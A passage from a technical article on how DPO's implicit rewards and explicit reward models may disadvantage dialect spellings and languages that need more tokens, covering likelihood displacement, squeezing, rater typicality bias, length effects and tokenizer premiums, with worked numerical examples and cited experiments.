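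An accuracy of 0.02 is much worse than guessing, so the implicit rewards had reversed the ranking rather than just failed to learn it. A negative ρ could produce such a reversal, but the particular wording may have contributed too. Two of the four rejected training answers began with "My", and so did both of the paraphrased preferred answers, so training had been lowering the probability of the word that opened the correct paraphrases. This is still reward attaching to tokens instead of meaning, but different paraphrases might not have produced such a complete reversal.

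The experiment is also deliberately extreme, with only eight training answers and 50 passes through the data. On ordinary chat data, implicit rewards ranked 58% of paraphrased pairs correctly. The Persona result shows that an implicit reward can fail to carry over to an answer with the same meaning in different words, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens with dialect.

### When another spelling gains instead

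DPO trains a model to widen the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, so both can fall as long as the rejected one falls further. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for a drop in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while the training loss also falls. Because probabilities sum to one, the lost probability moves to other answers, and in the paper's simplest experiments much of it went to other spellings of the preferred word.

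They again used Persona, this time with single-token answers. They first fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens and then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, repeating this for ten prompts. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. The tokens that gained most included lowercase "yes" and versions of both words that begin with a space. For OLMo-1B, "Yes" fell from 0.96 to 0.27, with similar gains.

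The preferred answer's probability fell from 0.99 to 0.03, which is an implicit reward of −0.35 at β = 0.1. The lower-case "yes", which raters never compared with anything, became more likely, so its implicit reward was positive. This biases the score toward the unseen spelling, the opposite of the four-word example.

The difference comes from the hidden representation, which moves in this experiment. An update on "Yes" over "No" pushes it in the direction W(Yes) − W(No), where W(z) is the vector for token z in the unembedding matrix. The score of any other token z then changes in proportion to

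⟨ W(z), W(y⁺) − W(y⁻) ⟩

The score for "yes" goes up, probably because its vector resembles the one for "Yes" more than the one for "No". A dialect spelling could benefit in the same way if its vector is close to that of the standard form. Rare tokens may have less accurate vectors because they appear less often in pretraining, but the experiment includes no rare spellings with which to test this.

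Preference training can also change the meaning of a model's answer, which is much worse than changing its spelling. When the preferred and rejected words have similar meanings, subtracting one word's vector from the other's removes much of what they share, and the remaining direction may favor an unrelated or even opposite word. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and raised that of "Yes". In a larger experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

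"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" traces much of the displacement in longer answers, where training lowers the probability of the preferred answer, to pairs in which the preferred and rejected answers have similar hidden representations. Its centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score sums the representations along each answer, takes the inner product of the two totals, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred answer's total. Removing the pairs with the highest scores from the training data largely prevented the loss of refusals.

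Adding training pairs that differ only in spelling, an obvious remedy for spelling bias, might cause displacement because the two answers in each pair would probably have very similar representations. The tokens involved would determine whether the probability then went to a harmless third spelling or to something else.

Displacement also means that a negative implicit reward isn't by itself a sign of bias. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarizes an argument based on the average log-ratio over answers from the reference model:

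E[ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ] = −KL( π_ref ‖ π )

A KL divergence is never negative, so this average can never be positive. Any training that changes the policy lowers the average implicit reward of the answers that the reference model tends to write. If the preferred answers resemble those, as they often do after fine-tuning on them, their average reward tends to fall too. (The summary calls the fall inevitable, but the equation guarantees it only when the preferred answers follow the reference model's own distribution.)

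### How pushing down one answer can hurt unlikely ones

After training starts but before it reaches the ideal optimum, a low reference probability can lower an answer's implicit reward. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a "squeezing effect" in which lowering the probability of a rejected answer moves probability toward the outputs that were already most likely under the model.

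Suppose the policy gives "tonight" a probability of 0.80, "later" 0.10, "tonite" 0.08 and "tomorrow" 0.02. An update meant only to make "tomorrow" less likely lowers its score by some amount s, but also raises every word's score by s times that word's own probability. With s = 1, "tonight" gains 0.80 and "tonite" gains 0.08. Converting the scores back to probabilities gives "tonight" 0.90, "later" 0.056, "tonite" 0.044 and "tomorrow" 0.004. The probability of "tonite" has almost halved, although the update had nothing to do with spelling.

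If the policy was identical to the reference model before this update, the implicit reward of "tonite" at β = 0.1 is now about 0.07 lower than that of "tonight". Here the low reference probability itself biased the score. The bias also affects standard words, since "later" loses almost as much reward as "tonite" and only the most likely word gains any.

DPO also pushes up the probability of the preferred answer. In the four-word example, the side effects of the two pushes canceled exactly because both answers were single words after the same prompt. In longer answers, the text before each token differs once the answers diverge, so the side effects cancel only partly. The squeezing that remains has to be measured by experiment.

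Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked the log-probabilities of several answers to 500 of the training prompts, including rephrasings by ChatGPT that the models never trained on. An answer's implicit reward is β times the change in its log-probability since the start of DPO, so these measurements also show how the rewards developed.

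Almost everything they tracked became less likely. Probability fell most slowly for the preferred answers, then for their rephrasings, then for rephrasings of the rejected answers, and fastest for the rejected answers themselves. A rephrased preferred answer therefore had a lower implicit reward than the original, as the four-word example suggests. But on average it still had a higher reward than a rephrased rejected answer, so some of the preference carried over to new wording. This result is milder than the reversal on Persona and comes from more realistic data. However, the rephrasings were in standard English, so the result might differ for dialects.

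To find where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland looked at the most likely token at each position, given the earlier tokens of the preferred answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data, faster than that of the preferred answers had risen during ordinary fine-tuning. The policy had become more confident in its existing first choices, which would usually be standard spellings.

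Squeezing is worst when the model already gives the rejected answer a very low probability. This is common when people or other models wrote the training answers, and probably more so when the answers are in dialect. If both answers in a pair are in dialect, pushing down the rejected one could therefore move probability toward standard English and perhaps also lower the rewards of other dialect answers.

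Later work also traces the problem to rejected answers. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already separates well from preferred ones but that still produce too large a gradient. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that updates against rejected answers grow fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply, and proposes an optimizer that dampens these updates.

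Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to fine-tune first on both the preferred and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones are less unlikely when DPO begins. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than the usual one. After four passes of DPO it was better, and ChatGPT chose its answers 69% of the time and Claude 60%. This suggests including dialect text in fine-tuning, even answers of middling quality, though the experiment didn't try that.

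Low reference probability may also make the reward noisier. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-training methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) call the implicit reward "poorly calibrated" where the reference probability is small. This could be because the reward depends on ratios. An increase from one in a million to two in a million raises the reward as much as an increase from 0.4 to 0.8, so a tiny accidental shift can greatly change the reward of an unlikely answer. Such noise could cause an accuracy gap.

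### Labels that favor familiar text

So far, the bias has come from training. It can also come from the labels if people prefer text that seems familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and model it as

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, α is the strength of the bias and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. Here π_ref is a pretrained base model, whose log-likelihood serves as a measure of how typical the text is.

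To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more likely answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with likelihoods from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 ± 0.07 with those from GLM 4.5 Base.

But a clear, well-organized answer may be both more probable and more helpful than a confusing one with the same facts. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that text sampled to be improbable is often defective. Some of the measured effect may therefore be a reasonable preference for better writing. HelpSteer also doesn't isolate spelling or dialect.

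If raters do have this bias, it changes the ideal result of DPO. Putting the biased reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ exp( r_true(x,y)/β ), with γ = 1 + α/β

If there is no typicality bias, γ is 1 and equally useful answers keep their odds under the reference model, but any positive α raises γ above 1 and makes those odds more extreme. The implicit reward at the optimum also contains the term α log π_ref(y|x), so unlikely text has a lower reward even after perfect training.

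The size of this effect is much less certain than its direction. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7, which would turn odds of 9 to 1 into about 2.5 million to 1. But this estimate of α can't simply be used in the formula for the policy, because Zhang and colleagues calculated it from the average log-likelihood per token, and the formula uses the total for the whole answer.

The effect is far smaller with the per-token average. Replacing "tonight" with "tonite" in a 100-token answer lowers the average by log 9 divided by 100, or about 0.022. Multiplying by 0.57 gives a reward difference of about 0.013. If α is on the Bradley-Terry scale, 50.3% of raters would choose the standard spelling, and at β = 0.1 the odds in favor of "tonight" would rise from 9 to 1 to about 10 to 1. With thirty such spellings in the answer, about 59% of raters would choose the standard version. A single unusual spelling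 would therefore hardly matter, but raters could noticeably mark down a passage written throughout in dialect.

More data doesn't remove a bias that raters share. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated preference reward can preserve a bias toward typical text.

Replacing human raters with language models may not help either. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites a 2024 study by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that a model favors its own writing because it favors any text it predicts easily, whoever wrote it. Such a judge would tend to mark down dialect writing that it predicts poorly, and a model trained on its labels with DPO would learn the same bias.

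## How do response length and token counts change the reward?

The implicit reward adds up one log-ratio per token, so it can depend on how many tokens an answer has as well as on how likely they are. Unusual spellings and less-resourced languages often need more tokens for the same content. If the average log-ratio per token stays the same, extra tokens lower the reward of text that training has made less likely and raise the reward of text it has made more likely. But splitting a word into more tokens can also leave its total log-ratio, and therefore the reward, unchanged.

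### Length amplifies the average log-ratio

If an answer has T tokens and the mean of their log-ratios is m, then

implicit reward = β × T × m

With β = 0.1, a 100-token answer has a reward of 0.5 if its mean log-ratio per token is 0.05 and −0.5 if the mean is −0.05. If the same content takes 250 tokens in another language and the mean is the same, the rewards are 1.25 and −1.25.

The sign of the mean depends partly on where the text came from. Suppose the reference model gives "tonight" a probability of 0.9 and "tonite" a probability of 0.1, and DPO changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. The log-ratio is −0.12 for "tonight" and 0.69 for "tonite". If the reference model generates the word, the average log-ratio is −0.037, because it usually generates "tonight", which DPO made less likely. If the trained policy generates the word, the average is 0.044.

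For any change to the policy, the KL identity in the previous section implies that the average log-ratio can't be positive for tokens sampled from the reference model. For tokens sampled from the policy, the average is KL(π ‖ π_ref), which can't be negative. Each additional token therefore tends to lower the reward of text sampled from the reference model and raise the reward of text sampled from the policy.

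Preference data usually resembles the reference model's text more than the trained policy's. When Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on the preferred summaries in a Reddit dataset before DPO, the rewards of both preferred and rejected summaries fell during DPO. Without this fine-tuning, the rewards of the preferred summaries stayed above zero. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) also found that DPO generally lowered token probabilities.

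The mean is therefore probably often negative for text that people wrote, including dialect text, and needing more tokens would then be a disadvantage. But the mean need not be negative, and a dialect that training happened to make more likely would benefit from its extra tokens.

### When extra tokens change the ranking

For a pair of answers with lengths T⁺ and T⁻ and mean log-ratios m⁺ and m⁻, a little algebra splits the margin into two parts:

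margin = β × [ T̄ (m⁺ − m⁻) + m̄ (T⁺ − T⁻) ]

Here T̄ is the average of the two lengths and m̄ is the average of the two means. The first part compares the answers' per-token means. The second comes from the difference in length, and it favors the longer answer if m̄ is positive and the shorter one if m̄ is negative.

Suppose both answers are in the same language and the tokenizer needs 2.5 times as many tokens for it as for English. If the mean log-ratios are the same as in English, both parts of the margin grow by a factor of 2.5. The margin can't change sign, so the extra tokens don't cause an accuracy gap. They act like a larger β because, as *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out, DPO applies the same β to every token. For example, a margin of 0.5 becomes 1.25, and the weight that DPO puts on the pair falls from 0.38 to 0.22. DPO's updates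 would then shrink toward zero after a smaller change per token.

If two answers are in different languages or spellings, their token counts can change which one ranks higher. Suppose β is 0.1, a correct answer has a mean log-ratio of −0.04 and a wrong one has a mean of −0.05. If both have 100 tokens, their rewards are −0.4 and −0.5, so the correct answer ranks higher. If the correct answer is in a dialect that needs 150 tokens, its reward falls to −0.6 and it ranks lower. When the means are positive, extra tokens can help a wrong answer. A wrong answer with a mean of 0.04 and 150 tokens gets a reward of 0.6, while a correct answer with a mean of 0.05 and 100 tokens gets 0.5.

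The mean log-ratio per token may change as the number of tokens grows, though all of these examples assume that it doesn't. Suppose "tonite" is a single token and DPO raises its probability from 0.01 to 0.02. Its log-ratio is log 2, or 0.69. If the tokenizer instead splits the word into "ton", which goes from 0.02 to 0.04, and "ite", which stays at 0.5, the probability of the whole word still goes from 0.01 to 0.02. The split doubles the number of tokens and halves the mean, so the total log-ratio is still 0.69 and the reward is the same.

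The number of tokens also doesn't affect the implicit reward at DPO's ideal optimum, where it depends only on the answer's true reward and the prompt. Extra tokens can bias the implicit reward only if training falls short of that optimum in a way that depends on how the text is split into tokens, for example by lowering every token's probability by a similar amount.

Some evidence suggests that log-ratios vary widely between tokens. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and made the salary and position wrong. The implicit reward changed mostly at the wrong words, while the other tokens kept similar values. Liu and colleagues compared token probabilities before and after DPO and found that a small share changed much more than the rest. If most tokens have log-ratios near zero, a few extra tokens in the middle of a word may add little to the reward. However,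 the summary is a single illustrative example, and neither paper looked at rare words split into several tokens.

DPO doesn't need the policy and the reference model to split text the same way, because the reward uses only each model's total log-probability for the answer. Liu and colleagues trained Tulu 2 7B with the much larger Llama 3 70B Instruct as its reference model, although the two have different tokenizers. The trained model scored 11.17 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 10.46 for the best version that used a copy of the starting model as its reference. This shows that DPO can work when the tokens don't match, but it doesn't test whether the rewards were fair to text with many tokens.

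### How much longer DPO makes answers

Most of the evidence on length concerns answers that say more, rather than the same content split into more tokens. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations and on Reddit summaries. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the conversations, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the summaries. The preferred answers were thus only 5% and 8% longer, but the trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. On the conversations, answers became almost twice as long as the fine-tuned starting model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data.

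Park and colleagues then found little or no correlation between implicit reward and length on the preferred and rejected answers from the datasets, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in reward on answers the trained policies generated. They conclude that the policy exploits errors in its own implicit reward on text unlike the training data.

Part of this contrast may arise because the reward is a sum over tokens. Tokens that the policy chooses have a positive log-ratio on average, so its longer answers would tend to get more reward even if raters had never cared about length. On the dataset's answers, the mean log-ratio is often close to zero or negative, so there is no reason to expect the same pattern. A correlation between length and reward on the policy's own answers is therefore weaker evidence of a learned preference for length than it seems.

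Liu and colleagues found a more direct cause of long answers. DPO lowered the probability of the end-of-sequence token, which ends an answer, by a larger factor than that of any other common token. After DPO training, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B's average answer grew from 205 to 359 tokens at the β that scored best on AlpacaEval 2. With a reference-free reward, it grew to 745. So dividing by the reference model's probability seems to limit the problem rather than cause it, although the two runs used very different values of β (0.01 for DPO and 100 for the reference-free version).

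The size of the effect varies greatly between models. In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to two models with the same UltraFeedback data. Answers from Tulu 2 13B grew from 262 to 372 tokens, while those from Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed almost the same length, at 421 and 422. Lu and colleagues suggest that the Llama model's answers didn't grow because its developers had already put it through preference training.

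Considering more candidates in a search for likely answers can also make the answers longer. Rafailov and colleagues generated summaries from their DPO-trained models using beam search, which keeps several partial answers at each step and continues the most probable ones. Keeping five candidates raised the win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4, which judged the summaries, tends to prefer long answers.

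### Long answers in the data or long sums in the loss?

A model could learn to write long answers because raters preferred them, or because DPO sums log-ratios over tokens. A length bias can also arise without this sum. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length biases in every explicit reward model it tested, although those models compute a single score for the whole answer. An older model gave long correct answers higher scores, while several newer ones gave them lower scores, apparently because their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length.

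Lu and colleagues tried to separate the two causes. From UltraFeedback, they took two sets of 27,000 pairs, one where the preferred answer was always longer and one where it was always shorter. They trained Tulu 2 13B on each set and on the full data, once with DPO and once with their own method, SamPO, which counts the same number of tokens from both answers. The table shows the average score on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Before preference training, the model scored 49.69.

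| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer longer | 50.99 | 50.75 |
| Preferred answer shorter | 40.59 | 49.73 |
| Full data | 51.97 | 52.81 |

Comparing the columns holds the data fixed, and on the pairs with shorter preferred answers, SamPO avoided almost all of the damage. The way DPO adds up tokens therefore seems to matter when the two answers differ in length. Comparing the rows doesn't isolate length, because they contain different pairs. Perhaps a short answer had to be better in some other way to beat a longer one.

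Lu and colleagues' explanation is less convincing. They argue that DPO overestimates the reward of a longer preferred answer, so such pairs contribute more to training. But the decomposition of the margin shows that extra length raises the reward only when the mean log-ratio is positive. An overestimated margin also reduces the weight on a pair, although a longer answer does add more terms to the gradient. The collapse on short preferred answers could instead happen because a long rejected answer gives DPO more tokens to push down, and pushing them down can damage the model as described in the previous section.

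Later results also suggest that equalizing the number of tokens doesn't reliably make answers shorter. *BA-DPO* (2026) tested several methods on MultiPref, a dataset labeled by real annotators, using models of 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's at both sizes. The explicit length penalty proposed by Park and colleagues removed 77% to 89% of the length that DPO had added, but it overcorrected, so the policy favored the shorter answer in a pair.

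With real annotators, the right correction for length is hard to define because a longer answer is sometimes better. *BA-DPO* estimated the bias at 0.99 when it counted every win for the longer answer as bias, and at 0.69 to 0.81 when it learned the estimate during training. A judge's scores don't show how much to correct either, since at 8 billion parameters they ranked the methods in the same order as their average response length.

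For dialects, it matters whether a length bias comes from the preference data or from summing the log-ratios over tokens, because the two call for different remedies. If raters like answers that contain more information, there is no reason to expect a dialect answer to benefit from extra tokens that add none. If the sum creates the bias, those tokens count whether or not they add information. *Limite 1B* gives this second concern as its reason for averaging the log-ratios instead of adding them.

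### How many more tokens do other languages need?

How finely a tokenizer splits text is usually measured by fertility, the average number of tokens per word. Fertility compares languages badly because Turkish, for example, often puts into one word what English spreads over several. The token premium is a fairer measure. It divides the number of tokens in a text by the number in an English text with the same content. It is also the relevant measure for the implicit reward, which is a sum over all the tokens in an answer.

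Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that token counts for the same content differed between languages by factors of 2 to 15, according to *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026). Ahia and colleagues compared 22 languages in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) and found that speakers of some languages pay much more than others for the same use of a commercial model, because providers charge by the token.

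If the mean log-ratio stayed the same, a premium of 15 would make a β of 0.1 act like 1.5. That is probably an extreme case, and the premium depends heavily on the tokenizer. *Inherited Weights* (2026) measured premiums for 31 languages and seven tokenizers using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Under one tokenizer, Brazilian Portuguese had a premium of 1.22 in one translation and 1.15 in another. Those premiums would raise the effective β by only 15% to 22%, and about a third of the larger increase could depend on the translator.

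The kind of text matters too. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) examines explanations of programming errors, which mix ordinary language with code and English error names. Those parts need the same tokens in every language, so the premium for a whole answer could be smaller than for a legal text. (Shared code also adds identical tokens to both answers in a pair, though their log-ratios can still differ with the surrounding text.)

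Some of the difference arises before tokenization. Computers usually store text in UTF-8, an encoding that uses one byte for an English letter, two for a Cyrillic letter and three for a character in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Nepali. The English word "nine" takes four bytes, while its Hindi equivalent, "नौ", takes six although it has only two characters. The byte premium between two languages is the ratio of the bytes they need for the same content, measured over whole texts.

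Many tokenizers start from single bytes and merge sequences that occur often in their training text. If that text includes enough Hindi, the tokenizer can store "नौ" as one token, and the byte premium no longer matters for that word. A tokenizer trained on very little Hindi may use up to three tokens for each character. A high byte premium can therefore contribute to a high token premium, but the two are different quantities.

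Removing the tokenizer doesn't eliminate the inequality either. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* says that models which read raw bytes eliminate the fertility disparity but need longer sequences. But if every byte is a token, a language's token premium equals its byte premium, so Hindi still needs more tokens than English for the same content.

*Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) investigates what drives token premiums. Adjusting the amount of training text for each language's byte premium had little effect, but letting tokens span the spaces between words reduced the gaps substantially. The paper concludes that premiums depend largely on how a tokenizer's design interacts with features of the language, so more training text alone may not be enough to close the gaps.

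### English dialects differ much less

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, measured the same thing within English, where byte premiums are not a concern. In one dataset, people rewrote tweets from African American English into Standard American English. The African American English versions averaged about 0.07 more tokens per word across the tokenizers of several models, including GPT-5, Llama 3 and Qwen 3. One reason is that a tokenizer may split spellings like "buildin'" into pieces.

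A second dataset uses rules to convert the same English passages into five dialects. The versions in African American, Appalachian and Chicano English typically had more tokens than the standard text, while those in Indian and Singaporean English had fewer. The order was the same for every family of tokenizers. So nonstandard English doesn't always need more tokens. Some of the differences may come from the rules, which might drop small words such as articles, so natural writing in these dialects could give different results.

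These gaps are too small to produce a large bias on their own. In a 100-word answer, 0.07 extra tokens per word adds seven tokens. With β = 0.1 and a mean log-ratio of −0.05, those tokens would lower the reward by 0.035, which corresponds to a 50.9% preference for the standard version under the Bradley-Terry model. The difference between 100 and 250 tokens in the earlier example lowers it by 0.75. For English dialects, the change in each token's probability during training probably matters far more than the number of tokens.

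Yang's other results support the same conclusion. She gave nine models reasoning problems split into single characters, which removed differences in how the tokenizer splits dialect words. The accuracy gap between standard and African American English narrowed in four models and widened in five. With both normal and single-character tokens, the models were more uncertain about the next token in the African American English version of 93% of the pairs. However, the models had learned from normally tokenized text, so the experiment doesn't rule out that tokenization caused some of the gap during training. It also didn't test DPO or measure implicit rewards.

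### Nobody seems to have tested tokenization directly

No published study appears to have measured how DPO's implicit rewards change when only the tokenizer changes. *CAPO* (Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal, 2025), a paper on preference training in several languages, comes closest. It claims that DPO's margin will be bigger in English than in Nepali for similar examples because the languages have different tokenization rates, and that this can bias training toward languages that need fewer tokens.

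If Nepali needs more tokens and the mean log-ratios are the same, the algebra implies a bigger margin in Nepali, the opposite of what Pokharel and colleagues say. They could still be right if DPO changes the probability of each Nepali token much less than that of each English one, perhaps because the model is weaker in Nepali. But then the cause would be weaker learning rather than the number of tokens. They give no measurements for Nepali, and their training data covers translation from English into eight other languages.

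They plot DPO's margins for those eight languages, but comparing the plots can't separate the effect of tokenization from other differences between the languages. Each pair in the data contains a machine translation and a version that a person corrected, and the amount of correction varies by language. Their own method increased the margins more in languages where the two translations shared less wording, with a correlation of −0.47. The difference in wording could therefore matter as much as the token counts.

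Researchers could test the effect of token count directly and fairly simply, because most tokenizers can represent the same string in several ways. They could use a DPO-trained model and its reference model to calculate an answer's implicit reward, first with the normal tokens and then with smaller ones. If the reward stayed the same, splitting the text more finely would be harmless for that answer. If it moved further from zero as the number of tokens grew, finer splitting would be amplifying the reward. Neither model would have had much training on text split this way, so it would be more convincing to train otherwise identical models with different tokenizers from the start, but that would take much more compute.

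## Do explicit reward models avoid these biases?

Explicit reward models avoid some of these biases but not all. They usually rank unfamiliar answers more accurately than implicit rewards do, especially English paraphrases. In one controlled experiment, however, translating the answers into French or Spanish reduced the accuracy of explicit models more than that of implicit ones. Explicit models also pick up preferences for particular words from the language models they start from. None of the experiments below used dialect writing, so they are only indirect evidence about it.

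### Unfamiliar prompts and answers

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same preference data. They started from three instruction-tuned models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B) and trained each on one of three chat datasets. They measured accuracy on held-out pairs from that dataset and on pairs from five others.

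The explicit model was more accurate than the implicit rewards in 52% of the experiments on held-out pairs from the training dataset, and in more than 90% on the other datasets. The implicit rewards were 3% less accurate on average, and 7% at worst.

A new dataset usually changes both the prompts and the answers, so Lin and colleagues also varied them separately, using Gemma-2B. To change only the answers, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts, generated new answers with two versions of Llama 3 8B and had GPT-4 choose the better ones. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The explicit model did better in both cases. The test with new answers is more relevant to dialect, but Llama's answers differ from the originals in content as well as wording.

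Less accurate rewards also produced a weaker model when Lin and colleagues used them to label new data. They began with a DPO-trained Gemma-2B that won 10.09% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, after a correction for length. In each round, the model wrote new answers, one of the two reward models labeled them, and DPO trained on the result. After two rounds, the win rate was 13.86% with explicit labels and 11.13% with implicit ones. (The bootstrapping method described earlier gained 8 to 9 points from implicit labels, but it used different models, a length penalty and some of the original preference data.)

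All of this was in English, and Lin and colleagues list other languages, code and reasoning as future work.

Two explicit reward models also outscored an implicit one on *RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark that tests reward models on a wide range of preferences. The implicit reward of a DPO-trained Tulu 3 8B ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, barely better than guessing. The explicit models, also built on Llama 3.1 8B, reached 64.7% and 68.0%. But they were trained on different data from the Tulu model, so the type of reward may not explain the gap.

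A DPO policy can become more accurate on held-out preference pairs while its answers get worse. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) compares DPO with reinforcement learning from an explicit reward on Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations. As the DPO policy moved away from the reference model, its accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving, but its win rate against the reference model peaked and then fell. With the explicit reward, the reward and the win rate rose together. In this experiment, though, the explicit reward did better only after the policy had moved some distance from the reference model. Before DPO's decline, DPO had the higher win rate at a similar KL divergence.

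### Paraphrases and translations

Razin and colleagues' Persona experiment used only eight training answers, but they also compared the two kinds of reward on ordinary chat data. They sampled 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and trained both kinds from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with three random seeds each. Both kinds fitted the training pairs with over 99% accuracy, so any difference on new pairs comes from how they generalize.

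The test set had 200 new pairs. GPT-4.1 paraphrased every answer in English and also translated it into French and Spanish, while the prompts stayed in English. Both answers in a pair always changed together, so the experiment can measure accuracy gaps but not score bias.

The table shows the average accuracy over all six models. It includes a second type of explicit reward model, whose reward is the probability that the language model answers "Yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. The last three rows cover tests of mathematics and code.

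| Test pairs | Explicit, output layer | Explicit, "Yes" probability | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 75.2% | 71.4% | 64.6% |
| English paraphrases | 68.7% | 66.7% | 57.9% |
| French answers | 64.5% | 66.0% | 61.6% |
| Spanish answers | 66.2% | 67.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench math | 51.3% | 49.7% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 56.5% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 78.6% | 83.0% |

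The explicit models with an output layer were right 66.5% of the time on average across the paraphrases and translations, and the implicit ones 60.2%. The explicit models were more accurate on the original answers and the paraphrases in all 18 comparisons (six models with three seeds each). In Spanish they were more accurate in 16 and tied in two, and in French they were more accurate in 13, tied in three and less accurate in two.

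Although these explicit models were more accurate in French, their accuracy fell by 10.7 percentage points from English to French, compared with only 3.0 for the implicit ones. For Spanish, the drops were 9.0 and 3.4 points. An explicit model would still be the better choice for someone who wanted the most accurate reward for French answers, but perhaps not for someone who wanted similar accuracy in English and French.

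The implicit rewards had less accuracy to lose, since their English accuracy was only 14.6 points above the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 25.2 points for the explicit models. But they also lost a smaller share of that margin in French, about a fifth compared with about two-fifths for the explicit models. The models that used the probability of "Yes" lost 5.4 points in French and had the highest accuracy in both translated languages.

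These differences are fairly uncertain. With 200 test pairs, the 2.9-point difference between explicit and implicit accuracy in French amounts to about six pairs. Rewriting may also have changed which answer was better, for example by tidying up a badly written one. Razin and colleagues read 40 of the paraphrases and found that 39 kept the original meaning, and GPT-5 mini flagged 9 of all 400. But two answers can keep their meanings when paraphrased and still become closer in quality.

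The implicit rewards did better in French than on English paraphrases, which is odd because the paraphrases presumably share more words with the training data. The coefficient ρ from the earlier analysis of training updates may explain this. It tends to be negative when two words could replace each other, as English synonyms often can. For a French word and an English word, ρ is close to zero, because a word from one language is very unlikely in the middle of a sentence in the other. English training would then interfere less with French answers than with English paraphrases.

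If this explanation is right, "tonite" should behave more like a paraphrase than a translation, because it competes with "tonight" for the same place. The paraphrases, where the explicit models led by 10.8 points, would then be a better guide to dialect spellings than the French or Spanish answers.

### Mathematics and code

The implicit rewards did much better than the explicit models on two of the three tests of mathematics and code, even though they were trained on general chat. They ranked 73.7% of RewardBench's math pairs correctly, while the explicit models scored close to chance. Average accuracy over all three tests was 72.0% for the implicit rewards and 62.1% for the explicit models.

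Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. Sensitivity to individual tokens may help here. Many of RewardBench's code pairs differ by only a token or two, and a sum of log-ratios may reflect such a change more clearly than a single vector that represents the whole answer.

The results were very different when Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 training pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect solutions to math problems. Both kinds of reward model ranked about 97% of held-out RewardMATH pairs correctly. But on RewardBench's math pairs, the explicit models ranked 98.8% correctly and the implicit ones 51.5%.

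Razin and colleagues classify this as a token-level shift because the subject is the same but the solutions look different. The difference is much larger than any in the chat experiment and suggests that an implicit reward can learn what correct solutions look like in one dataset but be almost useless in another. But the two datasets may differ in more than wording, so the paraphrases are a cleaner test. Neither kind of reward learned much about chat from the mathematics data, with accuracies of 43% to 49% on the original, paraphrased and translated UltraFeedback answers.

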